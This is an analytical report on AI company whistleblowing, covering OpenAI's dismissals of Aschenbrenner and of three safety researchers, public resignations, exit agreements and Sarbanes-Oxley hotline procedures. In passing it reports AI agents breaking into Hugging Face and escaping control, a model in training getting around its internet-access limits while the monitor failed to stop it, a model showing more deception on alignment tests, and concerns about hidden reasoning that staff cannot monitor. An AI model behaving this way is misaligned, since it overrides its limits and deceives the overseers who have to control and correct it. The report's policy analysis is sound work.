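Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, was much closer to an ordinary employee. The team studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

By his account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or its main research secrets. He shared it with colleagues and a few senior people, most of whom told him it was helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. He said that executives were very unhappy about this and that HR gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

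OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He said this was normal practice at the company and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that before the dismissal a company lawyer had questioned him about his loyalty and his activities during the crisis over Altman, and that the company told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him because of the security memo.

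OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure. It also rejected his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined the company. They may be referring to different incidents, because he said his happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee.

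Outsiders can't tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed him. It may have been only for sharing the document. But if he describes the warning correctly, the company would have treated a report to its directors as misconduct, which is significant whatever the reason for the dismissal. OpenAI's public denial addresses the dismissal but not the warning. Neither side has published a written HR warning, which would be easy to produce.

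The directors who received the memo do not appear to have said publicly what they did with it. Aschenbrenner's message reached them unfiltered, but he has not described any protection from the board when the company warned him. A rule requiring the board to approve any discipline of an employee who had recently written to it would have given him some protection and obliged the directors to hear the company's reasons first.

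His legal position was weak because he was reporting poor security, which was not clearly a breach of any law, and California's SB 53 did not yet exist. A researcher who sent the same memo today would have a stronger claim if OpenAI's security fell short of its published framework, though it would still be unclear whether the law covers a report to an outside director.

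## OpenAI, 2026: the dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the week of September 28, 2026. The three say they had warned the company about AI designs that would be harder for people to monitor, and Balesni says he discussed the problem with a board member. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. As in Leopold Aschenbrenner's case, the two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissal, but both have said much more in public this time.

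### How the researchers raised their concerns

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have worked through problems on an internal scratchpad, called a chain of thought, before answering. Staff can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to keep this reasoning readable. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

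By the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. According to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

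By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he shared it inside the company and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate, and Korbak became METR's main technical contact. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak also argued internally that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

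OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy asks staff to start with ordinary discussion of this kind, and the three researchers appear to have done so without using the Integrity Line. But ordinary discussion produces no case file or acknowledgment showing who raised what and when. OpenAI holds the Slack messages, and a conversation with a director may leave no record.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

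On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about an industry race toward models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

The security team then called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

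About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI did not name the researchers or the outside organization, but it alleged a pattern of misconduct in how the researchers handled research information. The Wall Street Journal did not then connect the dismissals with METR's investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak made that connection a week later.

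On Thursday, October 8, the three researchers published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the safety field. OpenAI replied on X the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

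The letter came after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them. If OpenAI punished the three researchers for raising concerns, it was over things they had said earlier, either inside the company or to outsiders the company had allowed them to contact.

### The two accounts

Financial Express printed OpenAI's October 9 reply, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarized the researchers' case. The table also includes what each side told the Journal.

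| Subject | The researchers | OpenAI | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had raised safety concerns and worked closely with outside safety groups | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns | What the investigation found |
| Leak to The Information | They were not the source and gave no outsider confidential information | They mishandled information outside company procedures | Who the source was, and which information OpenAI means |
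| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Whether other staff used it in the same way and kept their jobs |
| Contact with METR and Greenblatt | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt | Many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups | What each permission covered |
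| An executive's email | Wang had asked IT to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself | What it did object to |

OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but it did not describe the breach. It has some good reasons not to do so publicly, since employers usually keep personnel matters private and a detailed account of mishandled secrets could reveal them. Those reasons do not explain why it would withhold the details from the researchers, who say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

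OpenAI's explanation is hardest to follow in Wang's case. She says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, and she says the inbox was mixed in with her own on her phone. If OpenAI did not object to the access, it may have objected to how often she opened the messages or to something she did with them. She denies sharing the email's contents. She says she made her request to IT nearly a year before the dismissal, and it should be easy to find in the company's records.

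Knowing how OpenAI treated the other employees its security team questioned would also help. If it kept some who had used Signal in the same way but had never criticized its model designs, the researchers' explanation would look stronger. OpenAI's explanation would look stronger if it kept others who had criticized the designs just as forcefully.

The researchers also wrote that they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Those directors do not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied this. Even if it is true, a director who supported Balesni's proposal may not have approved every message he sent about it. Employees can easily mistake a director's encouragement for permission, particularly when there is no rule on who can give permission. Directors who speak privately with staff could prevent this by saying plainly which they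 mean and writing it down.

### How OpenAI's policy and the law apply

Balesni's proposal clearly fits the AI safety category in OpenAI's policy. Korbak's complaint about METR's access probably does too, because the investigation was meant to establish how dangerous agents had escaped. But the policy's rules against unauthorized disclosure and unapproved communication channels still apply, so an employee who raises a concern properly can be dismissed for later breaking one of them.

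OpenAI's objection to Signal has some merit, because investigators cannot check what someone shared in messages that have disappeared. The company may also need records of its staff's work on a major incident. But the objection is a weaker reason for dismissal if managers knew that staff routinely used Signal with outside researchers and did nothing about it. The three researchers say they followed the working norms of the time, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether it had warned staff before the leak inquiry.

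The researchers have a possible but difficult claim under California's SB 53. As safety and alignment staff, they probably count as "covered employees". Pachocki is probably an eligible recipient for a concern about model designs, because he has authority to correct the problem. The subject of the concern is a harder fit, because SB 53 does not require a model's reasoning to be readable. The researchers would need to find a broken promise in OpenAI's published framework or show a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

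After the Hugging Face attack, one could reasonably argue that agents with hidden reasoning could escape human control, one of the catastrophes SB 53 covers. OpenAI could answer that Balesni was proposing an industry rule about future designs and had not reported a danger from any particular model. Korbak's concern about METR's access fits the statute less well, since it does not appear to give private evaluators any right to see a developer's logs. Federal law is unlikely to help with either concern, because neither was about investors.

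Contact with METR is not a protected disclosure, because METR, like a journalist, is neither a government body nor part of the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI made this point in a post, which *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted on October 5, before the researchers had given their side. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but added that this did not make the dismissals right.

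A lawyer for Korbak might argue that METR acted as an internal investigator, since OpenAI had brought it in to find out what went wrong. That argument would be difficult to make because the statutes refer to another *employee* with authority to investigate. Korbak's stronger argument is that his contact with METR was authorized work, so it should not have counted as misconduct. OpenAI could still dismiss him for telling METR more than his assignment allowed, and California's whistleblower laws would not protect the extra disclosure.

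The researchers' best legal route is therefore to claim that OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns internally. If they could link those concerns to the dismissals, OpenAI might use the Signal chats to argue that it would have dismissed them anyway. None of the three appears to have filed a claim so far. A lawsuit would be expensive, but it could force OpenAI to produce the investigation file.

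### Responses from OpenAI, Congress and California

OpenAI's research leaders replied to the letter on the company's behalf. They agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said they would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. They did not mention any response from the SSC, the letter's first addressee, or say whether a director had reviewed the dismissals beforehand. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, could ask to see the investigation file without making it public, and could ask which directors had spoken to the researchers and what they had approved.

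Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 with 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

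OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers to the lawmakers, and a letter from individual members cannot compel it to answer. OpenAI's policy would let an employee answer the lawmakers directly, but SB 53 may not protect her if she does.

In the letter, the lawmakers also described an earlier case that more closely resembles the invented engineer's. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31. If the report is accurate, the employees warned people who could act on the danger but who also had a schedule to keep. It is not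 publicly known whether any director heard the warnings before the attack.

On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The suit is not about the dismissals, but it may matter to staff with concerns because Bonta's office was encouraging anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

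The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on the day of Bonta's suit. The terms limit what an employee can achieve by talking to an assessor. Apollo Research, another of the four, can publish information from staff discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so.

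### The claimed chilling effect

The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now, and are afraid of raising safety concerns". This is secondhand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, although a frightened employee might well confide in a former colleague first. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may have been afraid, or known too little about the investigation to take a side.

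Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. All three had openly criticized AI development while they worked there. Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Wang promoted a petition, which she and 1,385 others had signed, asking the US government to pace AI development. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI did not immediately fire them for speaking publicly, though their criticism may have made managers less willing to give them the benefit of the doubt when the leak inquiry began.

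The dismissals could discourage staff from speaking up even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who do not know which act led to the dismissals may avoid everything the three researchers did, including what OpenAI encourages. The phone inspections could have a similar effect, because someone who has messaged a director or a lawyer from a personal phone may now expect the security team to ask to see the phone.

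Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this. When it gave METR employee-like access in the fall of 2026, it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. With such a rule, Balesni and Korbak would have known the limits before they spoke, though it might not have helped them if the disputed information was about architectures.

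Figures on reporting before and after October 1 would be better evidence of a chilling effect than either side's statements. The share of reporters who give their names may be more useful than the total number of reports. If, for example, OpenAI's staff raised 20 safety concerns through Compliance and the Integrity Line in each of the third and fourth quarters, but the number raised under their own names fell from 16 to six, trust would probably have fallen. A change in the total alone would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI paused work on its most capable models that fall, which may have left staff with fewer new problems to report, while the publicity about runaway agents may have prompted more reports.

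OpenAI's directors should already be able to see part of this in the quarterly disclosures that SB 53 requires. The SSC could therefore test the researchers' claim without waiting for a public survey. It could also ask the outside assessors how many employees declined to speak to them.

Outsiders have fewer options. If AIWI's staff survey stayed open, AIWI could compare answers from before and after the dismissals. But it will not compare companies, so it would struggle to separate an effect at OpenAI from an industry-wide change of mood. It would be simpler to compare how many OpenAI employees sign the next public petition like Wang's with how many signed hers.

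## Why AI company employees go public

Most of the AI company employees who went public in 2026 either resigned or spoke out while still employed, but the three researchers OpenAI dismissed published their letter after losing their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic both had hotlines and written procedures by that year, but few of these employees have mentioned using them.

### The resignations and the July letter

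Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training new models, announced on X on September 8, 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years in the industry, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they expected every rival to be less careful.

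Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views by the next evening. Coxon told her that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the race would make it cut corners later.

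Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. In an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, he criticized OpenAI for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this guarantees failures, which become more serious as models improve, and that AI companies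 should run more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as calling his colleagues smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices".

Many more people went public without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. The letter appears to be the petition that Jasmine Wang promoted before OpenAI dismissed her.

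In 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to the company's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, about harmful images that Microsoft's AI image generator could produce. He said he had first raised the problem inside the company.

### Concerns that break no rule

Coxon could not easily have used Anthropic's noncompliance channel, because he was not alleging noncompliance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not commit the company to staying out of a race, and he had not seen it cut corners. California's SB 53 would not have helped him much either, since the danger he described came from the direction of the whole industry, not from any one model.

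Robinson had more to report, including one specific example, and OpenAI accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he described a model in training that got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. An engineer who had noticed that fault beforehand could have reported it to Compliance. But OpenAI had already disclosed the failure when Robinson wrote, and he was using it as evidence about the company's culture. He objected to how the company makes most of its decisions, while Compliance reviews individual ones.

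Jones complained about a specific fault in a product already in use, which is the kind of problem an internal channel should be able to handle. By his account, he tried the company first, then wrote to the board and the regulator. He went public because he was dissatisfied with the results of going through internal channels, so a better channel might have made a difference.

Staff may also feel there is no point in using an internal channel to tell directors what they already know. Robinson cited a warning from Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's safety committee, that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Coxon wrote that many executives privately express fears they play down in the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

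However, a director can worry about AI in general without knowing that a particular shutdown mechanism doesn't work. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring had that kind of information. It would have been new to most directors, who could have acted on it.

Directors may also share management's reasons for continuing development. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and a long pause would have hurt either company's prospects. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarizes a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than 20 interviews, that found researchers and executives at the two companies split over the pace of development. That report was about executives, though, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit board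 exist partly to resist commercial pressure. Neither Coxon nor Robinson appears to have said that he tested whether they would by writing to a trustee or director.

### An audience outside the company

Coxon asked for something no single board could grant. According to the translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought nobody should launch such a gamble from a private company's Slack. He hoped American developers would agree on a pace, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Even if he had persuaded Anthropic's directors to stop, OpenAI and the Chinese developers could have carried on.

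Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that leaders and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Two people also told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they jointly agreed to pause. An employee who wants an industry-wide slowdown therefore has good reason to address governments and the public, as the signatories of the July letter did.

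Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson considered staying to fight for fundamental change but found it next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. Of the people who resigned, he seems to have said the most about why internal routes were not enough, and his reason was lack of time. An employee can file a report in an hour, but changing how a company plans its launches takes months of work from colleagues who are busy with the next launch.

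### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI routinely had departing employees agree never to criticize the company. Those who broke the agreement risked losing all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

The news site Vox exposed the clauses in May, and OpenAI said within days that it would stop using and enforcing them. According to a letter to Sam Altman published by Senator Warren's office (2024), OpenAI told a group of senators in July that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees, had informed them in May, and had then sent a second message and updated its documents.

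On July 1, 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, alleging "systemic violations" of federal law. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. The group alleged that OpenAI's agreements had done this in four ways:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
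- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where the terms broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers argued that the SEC should act even if OpenAI was already reforming, because other AI companies might otherwise keep telling their staff to stay silent. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action in response.

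In their August letter, the lawmakers asked what would happen if OpenAI's Employee Handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. The handbook said staff could report to any government agency. An employee whose contract required the company's consent to do so would need to know which document took precedence, but she could hardly ask the legal department without revealing that she was considering a report.

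The agreements better explain why people stayed silent than why they went public. They penalized public criticism and, according to the complaint, restricted reports to the government, but they did not stop anyone from writing to a director, so if anything they should have pushed staff toward internal channels. Indirectly, they may have had the opposite effect, since an employee who learns that her employer put such terms in its exit papers has less reason to believe its promises about a hotline.

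By 2026 these terms no longer seem to have been a serious obstacle. Robinson criticized OpenAI in a national magazine days after leaving, and Anthropic limits its own use of such terms in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ordinary confidentiality duties may partly explain why Coxon and Robinson wrote about a race and a culture, and gave few details about particular models beyond what the companies had already published.

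### Retaliation, silence and safety in numbers

Fear of retaliation explains little about the resignations. Coxon left Anthropic about three weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, and neither he nor Robinson appears to have given fear of punishment as a reason for leaving. People who resign no longer risk dismissal, so fear is more likely to affect those who stay. Employees could reasonably avoid internal channels for fear of retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that HR warned him for taking a security memo to directors, and three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

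For AI company employees, embarrassment may matter as much as formal punishment. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long avoided speaking publicly because they feared seeming too alarmist or extreme. His organization benefits when insiders speak out, but the claim is plausible. A promise not to retaliate does not address an engineer's worry that her colleagues will stop taking her seriously.

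Some people go public because nothing seems to happen after they report a concern internally. This may fit Jones, who went to the board and a regulator after raising his concern inside Microsoft. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring reportedly got an answer. OpenAI's lack of a deadline for answering safety concerns makes unanswered reports more likely, but Coxon and Robinson have not said that they filed reports and heard nothing back.

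A joint statement is safer for employees than an individual one. OpenAI could dismiss three researchers, but no company could easily punish 1,300 signatories spread across several competitors. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff said they would leave, which showed how much a joint threat could achieve. After Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. She urged employees who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

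However, a letter for 1,300 people to sign has to be general. The signatories can ask for a slower pace, but they cannot report that nobody has scheduled the hacking test for Thursday's release, because perhaps only eight of them would know whether this was true. Workers seem to recognize these limits, and some joked to colleagues that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

Current employees can also speak individually, as Hubinger and Marks did. They spoke after Coxon's post had drawn enormous attention, and as heads of research teams they were probably harder to replace than a junior engineer.

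### How many people tried internal routes first

Employees who go public may have raised their concerns inside the company first. After Coxon resigned, The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees of several AI companies, and six people said some staff were pressing top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. At a meeting that week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. At Anthropic, one employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Many of his colleagues had evidently been saying the same things among themselves.

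These conversations would not appear in any hotline's figures. They also differ from a report to an oversight body, since the executives who heard the concerns had no obligation to pass them to directors. Mikita Balesni says he spoke to a board member, but he is an exception among the people who have described their efforts.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many staff use its internal channels. The lawmakers who wrote to Altman in August 2024 asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them and whether anyone had suffered for reporting. They wanted answers by August 22, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

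Without these numbers, outsiders cannot judge the channels from the resignations. Suppose 300 employees raised safety concerns internally in a year, their companies dealt with 280 of them satisfactorily, and five of the other 20 resigned publicly. Outsiders would see only the five resignations. They would see the same thing if only ten people had used the channels and five of them had resigned.

### The companies' case for internal reporting

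Companies have good reasons to want concerns raised internally first. If OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, publishing the details in Aschenbrenner's memo would have helped the thieves. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and a researcher who explains why a new model is hard to monitor by describing how it reasons may reveal its design to competitors.

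Settling many safety disputes also takes context that outsiders lack. A colleague who has used both versions of a model can judge in an afternoon whether an old test result still applies. The millions of people who read Coxon's post couldn't check whether any given safeguard at Anthropic was adequate, and he didn't claim that any had failed.

Insiders can also act before a release. The lawmakers noted in 2024 that OpenAI's employees seemed to have aired safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. In September 2026, however, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Management can therefore stop a launch on internal evidence, though in this case the evidence came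 from planned testing and, as far as anyone has said, not from an employee's complaint.

People who go public also have to defend their motives. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* mentions accusations that some of the public resignations were part of a coordinated effort to create distrust of AI. The people accused rejected this. An internal report raises fewer questions about motive, because the reader can check the facts without deciding whether to trust the writer.

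These arguments are strongest for a missing test or a security hole and much weaker for opinions like Coxon's and Robinson's, which revealed few secrets. Inside knowledge helps in judging how likely a model is to escape control, but it doesn't give a company special authority to decide how much of that risk everyone else should bear.

Going public may also have had some effect. Dario Amodei published his call to slow AI development on September 12, four days after Coxon's post, and Altman quickly agreed. But industry leaders were already moving in that direction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a slower pace on September 6, two days before Coxon resigned.

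## Audit committee complaint procedures under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the audit committee of a listed US company, the independent directors who oversee its accounts, responsible for a procedure that employees can use to report suspected false bookkeeping. AI safety staff have no equivalent legally required procedure for their concerns. Companies have run audit committee complaint procedures for about two decades, so there is evidence on how often staff use hotlines and how well they work.

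### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. In August of that year, Sherron Watkins, a vice president, had warned Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay had Enron's usual outside law firm look into her letter, although the firm had worked on some of the deals she was complaining about. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation. Enron also asked for legal advice about dismissing her and learned that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

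In June 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, found that the company had recorded ordinary costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and within weeks WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false entries. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July.

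Watkins and Cooper both had strong evidence. Watkins gave hers to the executive who had the most to lose, while Cooper gave hers to a director outside management. Cooper knew how to reach him because internal auditors deal regularly with the audit committee, but an ordinary accountant would not have known how. Section 301 gave all staff a similar route.

### What section 301 requires

According to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, section 301 of the act required the SEC to make the stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee doesn't meet certain standards. Every member must be independent, and the committee must hire, pay and oversee the outside auditors. It can also hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, so it doesn't have to rely, as Enron did, on the firm that advises management.

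Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committee to set up two complaint procedures, which Journal of Accountancy's *Whistleblower Tracking Sheet* (2010) quotes. One is for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints from anyone about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The other is for the "confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. A company that ignores these duties can lose its listing. KnowledgeLeader's *Complaint Reporting Process Questionnaire* adds that the failure can count as a significant deficiency in the company's internal controls.

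Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor the rules made under it tell the audit committee what to do with a complaint. The committee doesn't have to run the complaint procedure itself. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *Whistleblower Provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, lists steps that include deciding which people or departments will administer the procedure, getting the committee's approval and, if necessary, hiring a vendor to take anonymous complaints.

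| Question | What section 301 settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report? | Independent directors must set up the procedure | Who opens the report first |
| Who can intercept it? | Nothing | Whether lawyers or compliance staff sort reports before directors see them |
| Is the channel used? | The company must keep the complaints it receives | Whether anyone outside learns how many there were |
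| Is the reporter protected? | Staff must be able to report anonymously | Retaliation, which section 806 of the act covers separately |

### From the hotline to the directors

Suppose an accountant at a listed software company sees that her division has counted a contract as last quarter's revenue, although the customer signed it this quarter. She reports this anonymously through a web form. The vendor that runs the form sends her report to the company's designated contacts and gives her a case number so that she can log in later and answer questions.

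A compliance officer reads the complaint the next morning and has to classify it. If he treats it as a quarrel between the accountant and her division head, it goes to human resources, and the directors might see it only as one more closed personnel case. If he correctly marks it as an accounting complaint, it falls under the audit committee's procedure. Internal audit checks the contract, and the company's top lawyer reviews the findings. The committee then learns of the case, immediately if it looks serious and otherwise in a quarterly summary.

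Careful companies send complaints about the chief financial officer, the top lawyer or the compliance office directly to the audit committee's chair. This matters because fraud at the top costs the most. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, puts the median loss at $475,000 when an owner or executive commits the fraud and $50,000 when an ordinary employee does.

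Investigators in the study also reported that organizations that discovered a fraud alerted management in 64 percent of cases, the full board in 25 percent and an independent audit committee in 13 percent. Only a quarter of the organizations were public companies, and many of the others presumably have no audit committee, so the audit committee figure would be higher for public companies alone. Still, the figures suggest that most complaints stay with management, even when they turn out to be true.

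### How much staff use hotlines

The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case management software and so has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines are busy and useful. NAVEX was also Anthropic's vendor for anonymous reports in December 2025. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees in total.

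- The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record. The median was 1.19 for public companies and 1.94 for private ones.
- In the median organization, 55 percent of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), a competing vendor, puts the share at 56 percent among its own customers.
- Investigators found 44 percent of allegations at least partly correct. The rate was 50 percent for named reports and about a third for anonymous ones.
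- Complaints of retaliation made up 1.2 percent of all reports, and companies upheld 16 percent of those they decided.

NAVEX counts only customers that received at least ten reports in the year, so the true median reporting rate is probably lower. The rate also depends on what a company logs. Organizations that record only web and phone reports had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, against 2.36 for those that also record emails, letters and conversations with managers. An AI developer that logged every safety concern raised in Slack would appear to have a much higher reporting rate than one that counted only hotline reports, even if their employees behaved identically.

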